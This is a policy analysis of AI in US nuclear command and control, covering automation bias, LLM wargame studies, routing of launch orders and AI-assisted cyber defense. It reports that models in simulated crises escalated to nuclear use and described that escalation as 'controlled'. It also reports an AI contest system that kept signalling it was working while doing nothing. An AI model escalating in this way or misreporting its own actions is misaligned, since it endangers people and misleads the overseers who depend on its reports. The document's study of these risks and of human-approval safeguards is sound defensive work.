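The experiment is weak evidence of how an experienced missile-warning officer would behave. The cadets were volunteers from an introductory course who earned a tiny bonus on their marks. Their adviser was wrong about half the time, far more often than any tool the Space Force would accept, and they always committed to an answer before seeing its advice. An officer looking at a fused display may see the machine's conclusion first. Both differences suggest that overreliance could be worse in a real warning center. But warning officers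 know their sensors much better than cadets know aircraft shapes, and they work in teams, which should help. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, because participants never had a chance to act when the adviser was silent.

### Language models in simulated crises

While the cadet study tested how people respond to bad advice, other studies have used simulated crises to test what advice a language model might give. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis and found that the models were significantly more aggressive and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Both studies used older models and mostly short exercises.

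*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and much longer games. Three general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident.

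| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played only 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself, so 7 percent is a single case. Gemini chose full nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a less severe but already extreme choice.

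No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats seldom worked, since opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear-level moves.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne concludes that developers have to test a model under different time limits, because one that looks restrained in an open-ended crisis may become aggressive when time is short. But only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

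A caveat in a model's advice does not mean that the recommendation takes the risk into account. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", then escalated sharply on the same turn. In another, GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign with multiple strikes and described it as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". A reviewer therefore has to look at what the forces would do before reading the model's description.

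The high rates of nuclear use do not predict what an AI planning tool would recommend. The models played leaders with assigned personalities and were not asked to advise a cautious commander. A side could win by escalating, so some of the violence was a sound strategy within the game. No humans played under the same rules, so it is hard to tell how much of the aggression came from the models and how much from the game. A purpose-built tool might have different training, a fixed list of options and access to real plans. None of that guarantees restraint, and developers would have to test the tool directly. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends the testing of general models to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

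### Vincennes and Minab

In the best-known military case, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on July 3, 1988, killing all 290 people on board. According to a brief account by Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system, Aegis, had correctly classified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, wrongly overruled it.

The ship's recordings showed the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. The correct data was on board, but the captain heard a wrong reading of it and had only minutes to act. Someone therefore has to be assigned to reread the raw data, preferably someone who has not just heard that an attack is under way, because access to the data is not enough. Aegis was a conventional computer system, so the case shows how a crew can misread a display but provides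 no evidence about machine learning.

The role of automation bias is much less certain in a recent case. On February 28, 2026, during the US-Israeli war against Iran, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi uses the strike to illustrate the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without checking the intelligence behind them, and notes that the US military used AI to identify potential targets in the war. But that does not establish that AI selected the school. To show automation bias, an investigation would have to trace how the school became a target, what output the software produced about it and who checked that output. Without those findings, it is unclear what part, if any, AI played in the mistake.

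### A review that fits the time available

A useful review has to fit into the minutes that a crisis allows. In a 30-minute missile attack, officers might have ten minutes to assess the warning. They could divide the time roughly as follows:

1. In the first two minutes, one officer looks only at the separate satellite and radar displays and writes down what they show. He does not see the software's conclusion.
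2. Meanwhile a second officer reads the software's output, including its confidence and the sources it used.
3. By the fifth minute, they compare results. If they agree, they check that the agreement does not rest on a single sensor. If they disagree, they call the sensor sites.
4. By the eighth minute, the senior officer reports to the conference, including any disagreement and anything that nobody had time to check.

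The order of the steps matters more than the exact minutes. An officer who writes down a judgment before seeing the machine's, as the cadets did, can compare the two, while one who sees the machine's answer first may only look for evidence that supports it. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that the most effective designs against automation bias make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Complicated explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

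The software should state its uncertainty in a form that officers can use within seconds. "87 percent confident" is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool has been right at that score. "Right in 87 of 100 test cases like this one, none of them in wartime" takes longer to read but gives the officer much more information. The cadets' response to the adviser's test record suggests that showing such a record could affect how much people rely on the tool. If the software has no relevant test record, as with predictions of a foreign leader's response to a nuclear strike, it should state that no record exists instead of displaying a percentage.

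The second source has to be independent, so a second officer who has read the same summary does not qualify. In a missile attack, the second source is usually another type of sensor. In a slower regional crisis, it could be a group of country specialists who have not seen the model's prediction. Planners could also ask the model the same question with and without the deadline. If adding the deadline changes the advice from waiting to striking, they can then decide whether the deadline is real.

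Officers need to practice disagreeing, because a junior officer will rarely contradict both a machine and a general for the first time during a nuclear alert. Exercises could include cases in which the software gives wrong advice with high confidence, cases in which its advice is right but looks absurd, and cases in which it fails to raise an alert. Instructors should run these exercises on separate equipment and record who objected and how long the group took to respond. If officers see the software make mistakes only in exercises, they may still trust it too much on duty, so the staff should review its real mistakes in the same way.

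A reviewer's objection should lead to a second check rather than automatically cancel the advice. Suppose a tool produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer catches 80 of these but also objects to 5 percent of the right ones, which is 495. If every objection cancels the output, the review prevents 80 mistakes and creates 495 new ones. That would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong output did more than about six times as much harm as rejecting a right one (495 ÷ 80 ≈ 6.2). This is not a safe assumption in nuclear warning, because rejecting a true warning could also be catastrophic. If every objection instead leads to a second check, 575 outputs must be checked again, and the 495 mistaken objections mostly cause delay.

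Staff need a rule for what to do when time runs out before they have checked the machine's advice. They could mark the advice "unchecked" and pass it on, or leave it out and use a plan that people reviewed in peacetime. Withholding unchecked advice seems safer for a newly drafted strike option, because the president has other options. Withholding a missile warning would be dangerous, because it may be the only notice the president gets. STRATCOM would have to choose a rule for each type of output before a crisis.

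### The reply that people also make mistakes

Supporters of AI can fairly object that these safeguards are based on comparing software with an ideal officer. The crew of the *Vincennes* misread correct data. The West Point cadets got only 77 percent of their practice rounds right, although they had a clear view, no time limit and no AI adviser to mislead them. A tool that was right 95 percent of the time would have helped most of them, and a rule that let people override it whenever they had doubts might have removed much of the benefit.

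This is a strong argument for using software to recognize objects, because testers can count the mistakes people and machines make on the same cases. It is much weaker for advice about whether an adversary will back down, because there have been too few nuclear crises to show that either people or machines are reliable. Officers at separate sites can also misjudge the same event for different reasons and correct one another, while copies of one program will usually fail together.

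The fairest test would compare whole teams with and without the tool, on the same imagined crises and under the same time limits. It should count both the true warnings that teams dismissed and the false ones they accepted. The Senate committee's draft would help build a longer-term record by creating a database of failures, unintended behavior and near misses in military AI and autonomous systems. It would also make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that such systems work against adversaries who adapt, but the Pentagon's budget request for that year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

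## Routing orders to nuclear forces

After the president chooses an option, the order must reach missile crews, bombers and submarines, perhaps through a network that an attack has already damaged. At the March 2025 panel, General Neuman proposed that AI should find "the fastest and most secure pathway" from the decision maker to the forces. But staff already send a launch order over several paths at once, which is hard for any software to improve on when the message is short.

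### What followed the proposal

In the panel's transcript, Air & Space Forces Association's *Next-Generation NC3* (2025), Neuman said he expected signals "going in a hundred different directions", some of them compromised, and that a human operator could not tell which path was safest. Earlier in the session, he had said his command was looking at the latest AI technology and had listed verifying the signal from decision makers to the forces among the problems to solve.

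No public program, contract or test appears to have followed Neuman's remark. The closest match, the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Nuclear Command, Control and Communication* (2020), predates it. This call for research, with about $8 million available over four years, sought ways to route messages through networks of high-frequency radios, independent airborne networks that would give a message several paths, and real-time sensing of the atmosphere to keep links working. Neuman's idea would need all of these, but the call's technical areas do not mention AI, and it closed in September 2020.

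Two later notices are vaguer. Air Force Materiel Command (2025) invited new companies into a pool of suppliers for "advanced concepts" in NC3, without mentioning AI or routing. The schedule included a classified meeting with companies, so the concepts could include a routing project without outsiders knowing. The request for proposals for the first concept went out in October 2024, five months before Neuman spoke, so that concept cannot be a response to his remarks. Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *NC3 Specialized Engineering and Technical Services* (2026) seeks modeling, simulation and a comparison of alternatives for the Air Force's part of NC3, but its public summary does not mention AI. The only public evidence for AI routing is still an official's remark.

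### The paths an order can take

General Gebara told the same audience that the network mixes ground and space links so that no single kind of attack can cut the president off from the forces. The main paths are public, although many details are secret.

| Path | How it carries an order | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Landlines | Phone lines and undersea cables connect command centers; hardened buried cables connect missile crews with their silos | An attacker can map fixed routes and cut them |
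| Satellites | Protected satellites relay signals between command posts, aircraft and other terminals | Attacks on satellites or ground stations; disturbed signals after a nuclear explosion |
| High-frequency radio | Signals bounce off the upper atmosphere and come down beyond the horizon | Conditions change with the hour, the season and nuclear explosions |
| Aircraft relays | E-4B and E-6B aircraft pass on orders if ground centers fail | Few aircraft, which need fuel, crews and surviving bases |
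| Very low frequency radio | Shore stations and the E-6B transmit to submarines under water | Very slow, and normally one-way |

Seawater blocks most radio signals, but very low frequency waves, between 3 and 30 kilohertz, can reach an antenna about 10 to 20 meters down. A submarine can therefore stay hidden at greater depth and receive them through a wire or buoy trailed near the surface. The E-6B aircraft transmits these signals through a trailing wire several kilometers long. The data rate is far too low for conversation but high enough for an Emergency Action Message. A submarine cannot carry a transmitting antenna of that size, and answering by other means could give away its position, so the sender may not learn whether the order arrived.

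The United States has put great effort into adding paths for launch orders. Cortino and Murphy describe a system developed in 1961 that would have launched a transmitter on a missile to broadcast the orders if leaders could not send them any other way. In the late Cold War, as Hays recounts, the Pentagon also invested in the Ground Wave Emergency Network, a set of radio stations meant to keep working under nuclear attack. But Cortino and Murphy note that experts often question how well today's links would survive, and that the Pentagon is moving NC3 toward internet-like networks that it may not have tested for every kind of damage.

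### Routing as a calculation

Routing software works on a map of the network, in which every command post, relay and receiver is a point and every connection between two points is a link. It then takes four steps:

1. Estimate each link's chance of carrying the message.
2. Multiply the chances along each path, because every link in it has to work.
3. Choose the path with the highest result.
4. Change the estimates when links fail or recover, and calculate again.

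Suppose an order has to reach a bomber. The satellite path requires three things to work: the command post's terminal (97 percent likely), the satellite (95 percent) and the bomber's terminal (98 percent). Its chance of delivering the order is 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 90 percent. A path through a relay aircraft has two links, with 84 and 83 percent chances of working, so its overall chance is about 70 percent. A direct high-frequency radio link has a 50 percent chance. The software would choose the satellite path because it is the most likely to deliver the order.

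A large network has too many paths to list, but an ordinary algorithm can still find the best one. The software replaces each chance *p* with a "length" of −log *p*. Adding these lengths is equivalent to multiplying the chances, so the most reliable path becomes the shortest one. Edsger Dijkstra's algorithm, published in 1959, finds shortest paths efficiently. This step needs no machine learning, and engineers can prove that the method gives the right answer for the numbers it receives.

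The fastest path may not be the most secure, and the algorithm cannot determine how much speed to give up for security. If one path takes two seconds and has a 90 percent chance of delivery, and another takes 20 seconds and has a 95 percent chance, someone has to decide whether the extra five percentage points justify the 18-second delay. Planners could instead set a time limit, such as 30 seconds, and have the software find the most reliable path within it.

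Updating the map is also routine in civilian networks. In a self-repairing network, neighboring machines exchange short status messages. When several in a row fail to arrive, a machine marks the link as broken and notifies the others, and each recalculates its paths. The default wait is typically 40 seconds in Open Shortest Path First, a widely used internet protocol. Engineers can shorten the wait, but then brief interference may make the network abandon a good link. NC3 could use this method only in part, because a one-way broadcast to a submarine returns no status messages and some NC3 components, according to Gebara, are not really computer-based.

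### Where machine learning would help

Estimating the condition of a link, the first step, is the hard part. Simple statistics can do some of it. Suppose the software estimates a 90 percent chance that a relay is intact, and an intact relay fails to answer one test message in ten. After one missed reply, the chance that the relay is intact falls to 47 percent. After two, it falls to 8 percent, provided the same burst of noise did not cause both misses.

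Machine learning becomes useful when many factors affect whether a link will work. The quality of a high-frequency radio link, for example, depends on the time of day, solar activity, the frequency, the distance and any jamming. A model trained on past transmissions could use these factors to predict which frequency is likely to work in the next few minutes, perhaps before the operator has lost a message. Many military radios already do a simpler version of this by testing several frequencies and picking the one with the best measured signal.

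Neuman said that the Air Force tests its links regularly, so peacetime training data should be plentiful. Wartime data is scarce because the United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since the 1963 test ban treaty, and no one has recorded how today's satellites and radios behave after such an explosion. Developers would have to rely on physics and simulation for wartime conditions, which matter most. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, expect that automation may help launch orders get through when communications are degraded, but they mean mainly rule-based software, not trained models.

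### One path or all of them

Using the three paths to the bomber together does much better than using the best one. If they fail independently, the order fails to arrive only when all three do:

1 − (0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5) = 98.5 percent

The satellite alone has a 90 percent chance of delivering the order. Adding two less reliable paths cuts the risk of failure from one in ten to about one in 67. The table compares how the two methods perform when something goes wrong.

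| Situation | Top-ranked path alone | All three paths |
|---|---|---|
| The estimates are right | 90% | 98.5% |
| The software wrongly ranks the 50 percent radio link first | 50% | 98.5% |
| An attack has destroyed the satellite and the software has not registered it | 0% | 85% |
| There is an added 5 percent chance of a fault that stops every path | 85.5% | 93.6% |

The last row adds the shared fault to the ordinary risks. If the original estimates already included that fault, the best path would stay at 90 percent and all three together would reach 94.4 percent. Either way, the combined figure falls to about 94 percent, and adding more paths could not raise it above 95. Engineers would then gain more by finding and removing the shared fault than by adding a fourth path or ranking the three more accurately.

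Shared faults can be hard to find because paths that look separate may depend on the same equipment. Two phone lines from different companies may run through one trench. Colonel Rose told the panel that the military uses GPS to synchronize its networks, so an error in the time signal could disturb several kinds of link at once. Cortino and Murphy write that NC3 relies on commercial as well as government infrastructure. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that even the fullest descriptions of NC3 neglect a "staggering number" of networks and other systems outside it. A routing program that lacks data on these systems will treat the failures they cause on different paths as independent.

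The routing program can become a shared point of failure if every message has to pass through it. In this example, sending on all paths already succeeds 98.5 percent of the time, so even perfect routing could add only 1.5 percentage points. A program with more than a 1.5 percent chance of blocking the order would do more harm than good. It would be safer to use the program only for advice, so that the transmitters can still send without it.

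### When choosing a path helps

Sending a launch order on every path also means it arrives by the fastest one, without anyone having to predict which that will be. Picking a path in advance saves time only if operators would otherwise try the paths one after another and wait for a reply each time.

Choosing a secure path also matters less than it may seem. An enemy who controls a link might block the order, delay it or try to change it. Blocking one copy does little harm if others arrive, and the crew should reject an altered copy because it fails the check against their codes. The enemy may still learn that someone has sent a message, even without reading it. That could deprive the United States of surprise before a planned strike, which would be a good reason to avoid the link, but it would matter much less in a retaliation after enemy warheads have landed.

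Choosing paths is more useful for traffic that the network cannot send over every link. A secure conference between the president and his commanders needs a steady two-way link with little delay. Large files, such as images or new targeting data, could fill a slow channel and hold up more urgent messages. If only one satellite channel is left, somebody has to decide which messages go first. Software could compare the remaining links far faster than an operator, who might move a conference to a link that is about to fail.

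This kind of traffic may grow. Gebara said that a president might want to answer a regional nuclear attack with both conventional and nuclear forces, so communications have to reach both. When he was a young bomber officer, crews switched from a conventional mode to a nuclear mode that used different systems. The Air Force still manages NC3 separately from its conventional battle networks, but Gebara said the two teams were designing nothing "that could not at some point be connected". If the networks were joined, routing software could keep a flood of conventional reports off the links that a nuclear order needs, but faults on the conventional side could also spread to the nuclear side.

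A sensible design would combine the two methods. Staff would immediately send a launch order on every available path, and the software would use its estimates to decide where to repeat the message, which frequencies to try next and where to send a relay aircraft.

### Wrong estimates and deceptive signals

Wrong estimates do the most damage when they lead the software to drop paths. The simplest safeguard is a fixed rule that the software may rearrange the list of paths for a launch order but never remove one. For other traffic, planners could require at least two paths of different physical types, such as a cable and a satellite. Testers can also compare the software's predictions with the results of routine transmissions. If links rated at 90 percent deliver only 75 percent of test messages, operators should see the lower figure until developers correct the model.

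An enemy might cause such errors on purpose. In the earlier example, two missed replies cut the estimate for an intact relay from 90 percent to 8. An enemy could therefore jam a link for only a few seconds during the tests and drive traffic away from it for much longer. By doing this to several links, it could push messages onto one it could watch or block. Testing at unpredictable times would make this harder, as would requiring the software to retest a link before leaving it at the bottom of the list.

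Conversely, an enemy could send false replies to make a broken or captured link look healthy. Each terminal should therefore sign its replies with a secret key so that an outsider cannot imitate them. Signing does not help if the enemy has captured the terminal and its key, so operators would then need other evidence, such as a report from the crew by another path. Detecting an intruder inside the network is a separate job, but the routing software should treat a link as doubtful when the network's defenders do.

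Learned estimates also allow a slower form of attack. Horowitz and colleagues point out that manipulated training data can make a model learn the wrong thing, and that false inputs can cause a neural network to give a wrong answer with high confidence. If an enemy jammed high-frequency radio in every exercise for a year, the model might come to rate such radio as useless in a crisis. Operators could compare the model's estimate with a second one based only on physics and fixed rules. A large gap between the two would be a reason to distrust the model's ranking and fall back on sending the order over every channel.

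### Leaving out a command post

Software could route an order around key decision-makers, one of Hays's medium-risk examples, without malfunctioning. Suppose an order normally goes from the Pentagon through STRATCOM's operations center to a missile field. The software finds a direct link that is 20 seconds faster and uses it, bypassing the operations center. The missile crews receive a valid order, so the new route is better by the measure the developers chose.

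STRATCOM's staff may not know that the order has gone out. If so, they cannot report which forces have received it, and they might keep preparing a different option. If the president then wants to recall the bombers, the people relaying the recall may not know which aircraft are on their way. It might be worse if an airborne command post stopped receiving messages, because its crew could take the silence to mean that an attack had destroyed the centers on the ground.

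Planners should make each important command post a required recipient of orders rather than a point that every order must pass through. An order would go to the forces by every path and to the command posts at the same time, so the loss of one post would not hold it up. If all three paths ran through a post with a 95 percent chance of working, the effect would be the same as the 5 percent shared fault, and the chance of delivery would fall to about 94 percent.

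The software should not control which command posts receive an order. It could choose how to reach a post, but only an authorized person could take one off the list of recipients. Each post would confirm receipt when it could do so safely, and a missing confirmation would trigger an alarm and further attempts by other paths. If a post has to validate an order before the forces may act on it, the software must not be able to bypass that step. Bypassing it would also conflict with Congress's policy on nuclear safeguards. If an attack destroys such a post, its authority should pass to another post under rules people wrote beforehand.

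Testers could check all of this on a copy of the network. The Air Force Research Laboratory's call already asked for tools to emulate NC3 communications across several frequency bands. A test team could remove links and command posts in thousands of combinations, add false status messages, and run each case twice, once with the AI and once with the simple rule of sending the order on every path. The team would also have to count the cases in which a working command post never received the order, because counting only the orders that reached the forces would miss these failures.

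## Defending the networks against cyberattack

Routing software can steer messages away from a captured relay only if somebody has noticed the capture. General Thomas Bussiere, as head of Air Force Global Strike Command, called the cyber threat "probably the largest concern" in modernizing NC3, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. He also said a "digital backbone" would make the network easier to upgrade. However, if engineers can change software remotely, an intruder may be able to change it too.

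### What digital equipment changes

Until 2019, a command system for missiles, bombers and tanker aircraft ran on a 1970s computer with eight-inch floppy disks, as HSToday's *PERSPECTIVE* recounts. Few outsiders could have reached it. Admiral Charles Richard, then commander of STRATCOM, told senators that NC3 was relatively isolated and had tremendous redundancy, according to Potomac Officers Club's *USSTRATCOM Commander Confident About Cyber Resilience of NC3 Network*.

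Digital equipment weakens both protections. The Atlantic Council's *Modernizing Space-Based Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2024) warns that new digital interfaces and switches will give attackers more ways into every part of the space-based network. Redundancy offers less protection if the new equipment shares software. A satellite terminal and a high-frequency radio fail for different physical reasons, but if both run the same operating system, one flaw in it could stop both.

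Officials at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, told GAO that because of their age, today's weapons generally contain little information technology that is at risk, according to HSToday. Weapons due to enter the stockpile after 2030 may contain more.

Digital equipment can also record who used it, and defenders can repair it by sending it new code, neither of which is possible with an analog circuit. Monitoring software needs records of use, so AI could do little to defend the old analog network.

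### Laws, audits and a few remarks

Federal law requires STRATCOM and Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations, to assess every year whether nuclear command could keep working through a cyberattack by Russia, China or another threat. The law also requires a quarterly briefing to Congress on any intrusion or anomaly. The first assessment worried Congress enough that it demanded a plan to carry out its recommendations. The assessment is secret, and spokespeople for STRATCOM and the Senate committee declined to discuss it with Breaking Defense.

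The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2024 created a team for NC3 cyber defense (Defense One, 2023). The team's plan must follow "zero trust", meaning that the network checks every request, even from inside. *Title 10—Armed Forces* of the U.S. Code also calls for analysis of data from machines and network links, and for ways to investigate and repair problems quickly. AI could do some of this, but the requirements do not mention it.

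Under zero trust, defenders assume that an enemy is already inside the network. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, wrote in 2022 that years of experience supported this assumption for the department's networks. That judgment covers the whole department. DOT&E has also sponsored assessments of NC3 itself, but describes them as classified.

In January 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general began auditing how well the department reduces cyber risks to "high-risk" NC3 systems, according to the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026). No findings appear to be public yet.

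Officials have said very little about using AI to defend these networks. At the March 2025 panel, Colonel Rose said that "data or trends related to cybersecurity", or seeing what adversaries are doing, "could also be useful for decision makers". TWZ noted that she made the comment in passing, and suggested more broadly that AI could help defend NC3 against network intrusion and radio interference. Rose did not name a tool or network, or describe any action that software would take.

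General Cotton's October 2024 speech is hardly more specific, despite the Breaking Defense headline *AI has role to play in protecting American nuclear C2 systems* (2024). In the remarks quoted in the article, Cotton called robust cybersecurity critical to protecting NC3 from "attacks or manipulation" and separately said that AI provides "decision advantage", but he did not describe using AI to protect NC3.

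Cotton also wanted STRATCOM's data to become a "communal asset" so that AI could use it. Pooling the data would help train a monitoring tool, but it would also give an intruder more to steal or alter in one place.

Both statements are only vague official remarks. Scharre and Depp mention NC3 cybersecurity as an area of continuing work, which is slightly more encouraging, but they are writing from outside the government. The case for AI in this role therefore rests mostly on what such tools have done elsewhere.

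### Where a person has to approve

Network defense consists of several jobs, and a mistake can do much more harm in some than in others. The table shows a reasonable division of work for a network that must never stop carrying messages.

| Job | What AI can do | What a person should approve | What a wrong action could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws before fielding | Search code for weaknesses and draft repairs | Each repair and its installation | A bad repair stops every terminal that receives it |
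| Spotting unusual activity | Learn normal traffic and flag departures from it | Any change to what counts as normal | An intruder stays hidden |
| Sorting alerts | Rank and group alerts, draft summaries | Dismissing a serious alert or naming an attacker | Staff miss an intrusion, or leaders mistake a fault for an attack |
| Isolating a fault | Disconnect a machine or restrict its traffic | Disconnecting anything that carries orders | The defenders block a genuine order |
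| Restoring service | Compare a machine with a clean copy and rebuild it | The choice of copy and the reconnection | The intruder returns, or the terminal cannot read an order |

### Finding and repairing flaws

Finding flaws is the safest of these jobs for AI, because developers can do it on a copy of the software before any crew depends on it. One standard method is fuzzing, in which a program feeds another program huge numbers of odd inputs and records which ones make it crash. A language model can improve on this by reading the code and writing inputs aimed at suspicious passages. It can then draft a repair. Ordinary software rebuilds the program with the repair, retries the crashing input and runs the usual tests to see whether everything else still works.

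The best public test of the whole process is the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In the final, seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credits. The organizers had planted flaws in real open-source programs, but the systems could also find flaws that were already there. The results come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), except for the programming languages of the repaired real flaws, which come from CyberScoop.

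| | Planted flaws | Real flaws |
|---|---|---|
| In the software | 63 | Unknown |
| Found | 54 | 18 (6 in C, 12 in Java) |
| Repaired | 43 | 11 (all in Java) |

The teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and repaired 43 (68 percent). DARPA describes the 68 percent as a share of the flaws found, but it is a share of all 63; the teams repaired about 80 percent of the flaws they found. At the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37 percent and repaired 25 percent. An average repair took 45 minutes, and an average task cost about $152. The teams repaired none of the real flaws in C code, which matters for NC3 because programmers often use C for the software inside radios and other equipment.

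These are combined totals, and individual systems did less well. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the code and records of all seven systems. Several of the researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, but they also report that team's failures. They found that stability explained most of the gap in scores, more than skill at finding flaws. One large program needed about a terabyte of disk space and probably crashed two of the leading systems. Another system stopped permanently after its main scheduling computer ran out of memory.

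The winning system's failure is the most worrying for nuclear command. On one Java project, which held seven of the planted flaws, the system did no useful work but kept signaling that it was running. Anyone watching only that signal would have thought the software was being checked. A defensive tool in NC3 should therefore be required to find a harmless planted flaw periodically, to confirm that it still works.

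Most teams' repairs were correct more than 75 percent of the time, but two teams managed only 32 and 23 percent, mainly because they submitted bursts of bad repairs on a few projects. Under the contest's scoring, a system that was wrong half the time on a project lost only 6 percent of its points there. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), the organizers checked the submitted repairs by hand after the contest. Repairs to NC3 systems would need at least the same check.

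NC3 software would probably be harder to test than the contest programs, which came with ready-made tools for feeding them inputs. The organizers did not score five projects that lacked such tools. NC3 software may also depend on rare hardware, and its developers cannot send secret code to a company's public AI service.

Drafting repairs quickly also helps less when certification is slow. If AI drafts a repair in 45 minutes and the Pentagon takes six months to certify it, the flaw stays open for six months. The list of unrepaired flaws would become a valuable secret. Even a certified repair should go to one communication path first, so that a hidden mistake cannot stop all of them at once.

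The models of 2026 are considerably stronger than those in the contest. In May, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said there was broad interest across the government in assessing Anthropic's Mythos model. According to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* (2026), he called its ability to find flaws a "step function change" and wanted to repair government and private networks before adversaries had the same ability.

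Michael did not say how many flaws had been found or how often reported flaws were false, and he gave no indication that the assessment would include NC3. His remarks are good evidence that the Pentagon takes such models seriously, but they don't show how well the models perform on military code. The contest is still the better guide to that, though its success rates probably understate what current models can do.

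### Spotting unusual activity

Some intruders will get in through flaws that nobody found. To catch them, monitoring software learns which machines normally exchange messages, at what hours and in what amounts. It then scores each new event by how unusual it is. If a maintenance computer has contacted the same two machines every day for a year and one night contacts a third, the score should be high.

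NC3 may suit this method better than an office network does, because many of its machines do only a few things. In the simplest cases, a fixed list of permitted connections would work as well as a trained model and would be easier to check. Machine learning is more useful for detecting gradual changes, such as a terminal sending slightly more data each week.

But a nuclear crisis also produces unusual network activity. Within minutes, relay aircraft take off, commanders join conferences and rarely used terminals become active. A model trained on quiet days might flag the whole response as an intrusion. Developers could also train it on exercises, but no exercise will resemble a real attack in every respect. The monitor should therefore never be able to block an order merely because it is unusual.

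If an intruder is already in the network when training begins, the model will learn to classify that intruder's traffic as normal. If the testing office is right to assume that adversaries are already inside, developers have to search the machines for intruders before they record the training data. They also need a person to approve later changes to what the model classifies as normal, because an intruder could otherwise shift it a little at a time.

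### Sorting the alerts

Suppose the monitors produce 2,000 alerts a day, one of them comes from a real intruder, and the staff can examine 100. If they choose at random, they have a 5 percent chance of examining the intruder's alert. A model that ranks the alerts and puts that one in the top 100 nine times out of ten raises the chance to 90 percent. The staff can still check the original records for every alert they open.

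The remaining tenth is a problem because nobody reads the bottom of the list. Checking a few low-ranked alerts at random would seldom help, since real intrusions are so rare. A better test is for a separate team to stage harmless intrusions and count how many the model ranks too low for anyone to read.

Grouping findings by flaw matters as much as ranking them. In the DARPA final, the system that ran out of memory had produced more than 1,200 demonstrations of the same flaw, and a person reading them in order would have had little time for anything else.

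The contest also had the systems judge 13 warnings from code-checking software, eight of them valid and five not. Zhang and colleagues report that some teams confirmed a warning only if their system had made the program crash at the flagged spot, while others let a language model decide. The two best scores, 9.7 and 8.5 out of a possible 13, went to teams that relied mainly on a model's judgment. Thirteen warnings are too few to show which method is better, and crashes elsewhere in the systems also affected the scores. A sensible rule for NC3 would be to let a model's judgment raise an alert's priority but to require firmer evidence before anyone dismisses the alert.

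Alerts about NC3 can also affect decisions outside the network center. Cortino and Murphy warn that leaders could interpret AI-enabled harassment of parts of NC3 as an attack on US nuclear capabilities, and might blame the wrong country. If three terminals failed during a crisis with China, and a language model's summary attributed the failures to Chinese intrusion when the cause was a faulty update, the president might conclude that China was preparing a first strike. Software should report what failed and the available evidence, but analysts should identify any attacker because they can check the attribution against other intelligence.

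### Cutting off a machine

In an ordinary company, software can disconnect a suspicious laptop at once, because a mistake costs one employee an hour. In NC3 the same action could stop an order. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real, *H* the harm of leaving an intruder connected, and *C* the harm of disconnecting a sound machine. If disconnecting removes the threat, it does less expected harm than waiting when:

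*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)

For an office laptop, *C* might be one-ninth of *H*, so a 10 percent suspicion is enough to act on. For the last working link to a submarine, *C* might be nine times *H*, so the defenders should be more than 90 percent sure before acting. A single threshold for the whole network would therefore be wrong for almost every device and link.

The harm from a wrong disconnection also depends on how many paths are working. In the earlier example of an order to a bomber, wrongly disconnecting the satellite would do as much harm as an attack that destroyed it, making failure ten times as likely. If the software wrongly disconnected all three paths, the order could not arrive. An enemy who learned how to trigger these disconnections could then block orders without damaging any of the links.

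Fixed limits can keep defensive software from cutting off orders to the forces. The software could disconnect office computers and maintenance laptops by itself, since waiting for approval gives an intruder time to spread. For equipment that carries orders, it would recommend an action for an officer to approve. That officer should know what the forces need at that moment, which a network technician may not. No program should be able to disconnect a second communications path while the first is still down.

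Defenders can also restrict a machine without cutting it off. They might let a suspect relay pass only Emergency Action Messages. The relay could still delay or drop an order, but the crews' code check should expose a forged one.

### Restoring service

Staff usually restore a machine after an attack by erasing it and installing a stored copy of its software. AI could compare the machine with the copy, list every difference and work out which machines have to start first. An AI agent could also do the rebuilding, although a fixed script is safer for steps that never vary.

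Choosing which backup to restore requires human judgment. If an intruder arrived in March, a backup made in June may restore the intruder's access. A February backup would be clean but might lack the current encryption keys, so the terminal could appear to work but be unable to read a real order. Before reconnecting the terminal, staff should check that it reads a test message correctly.

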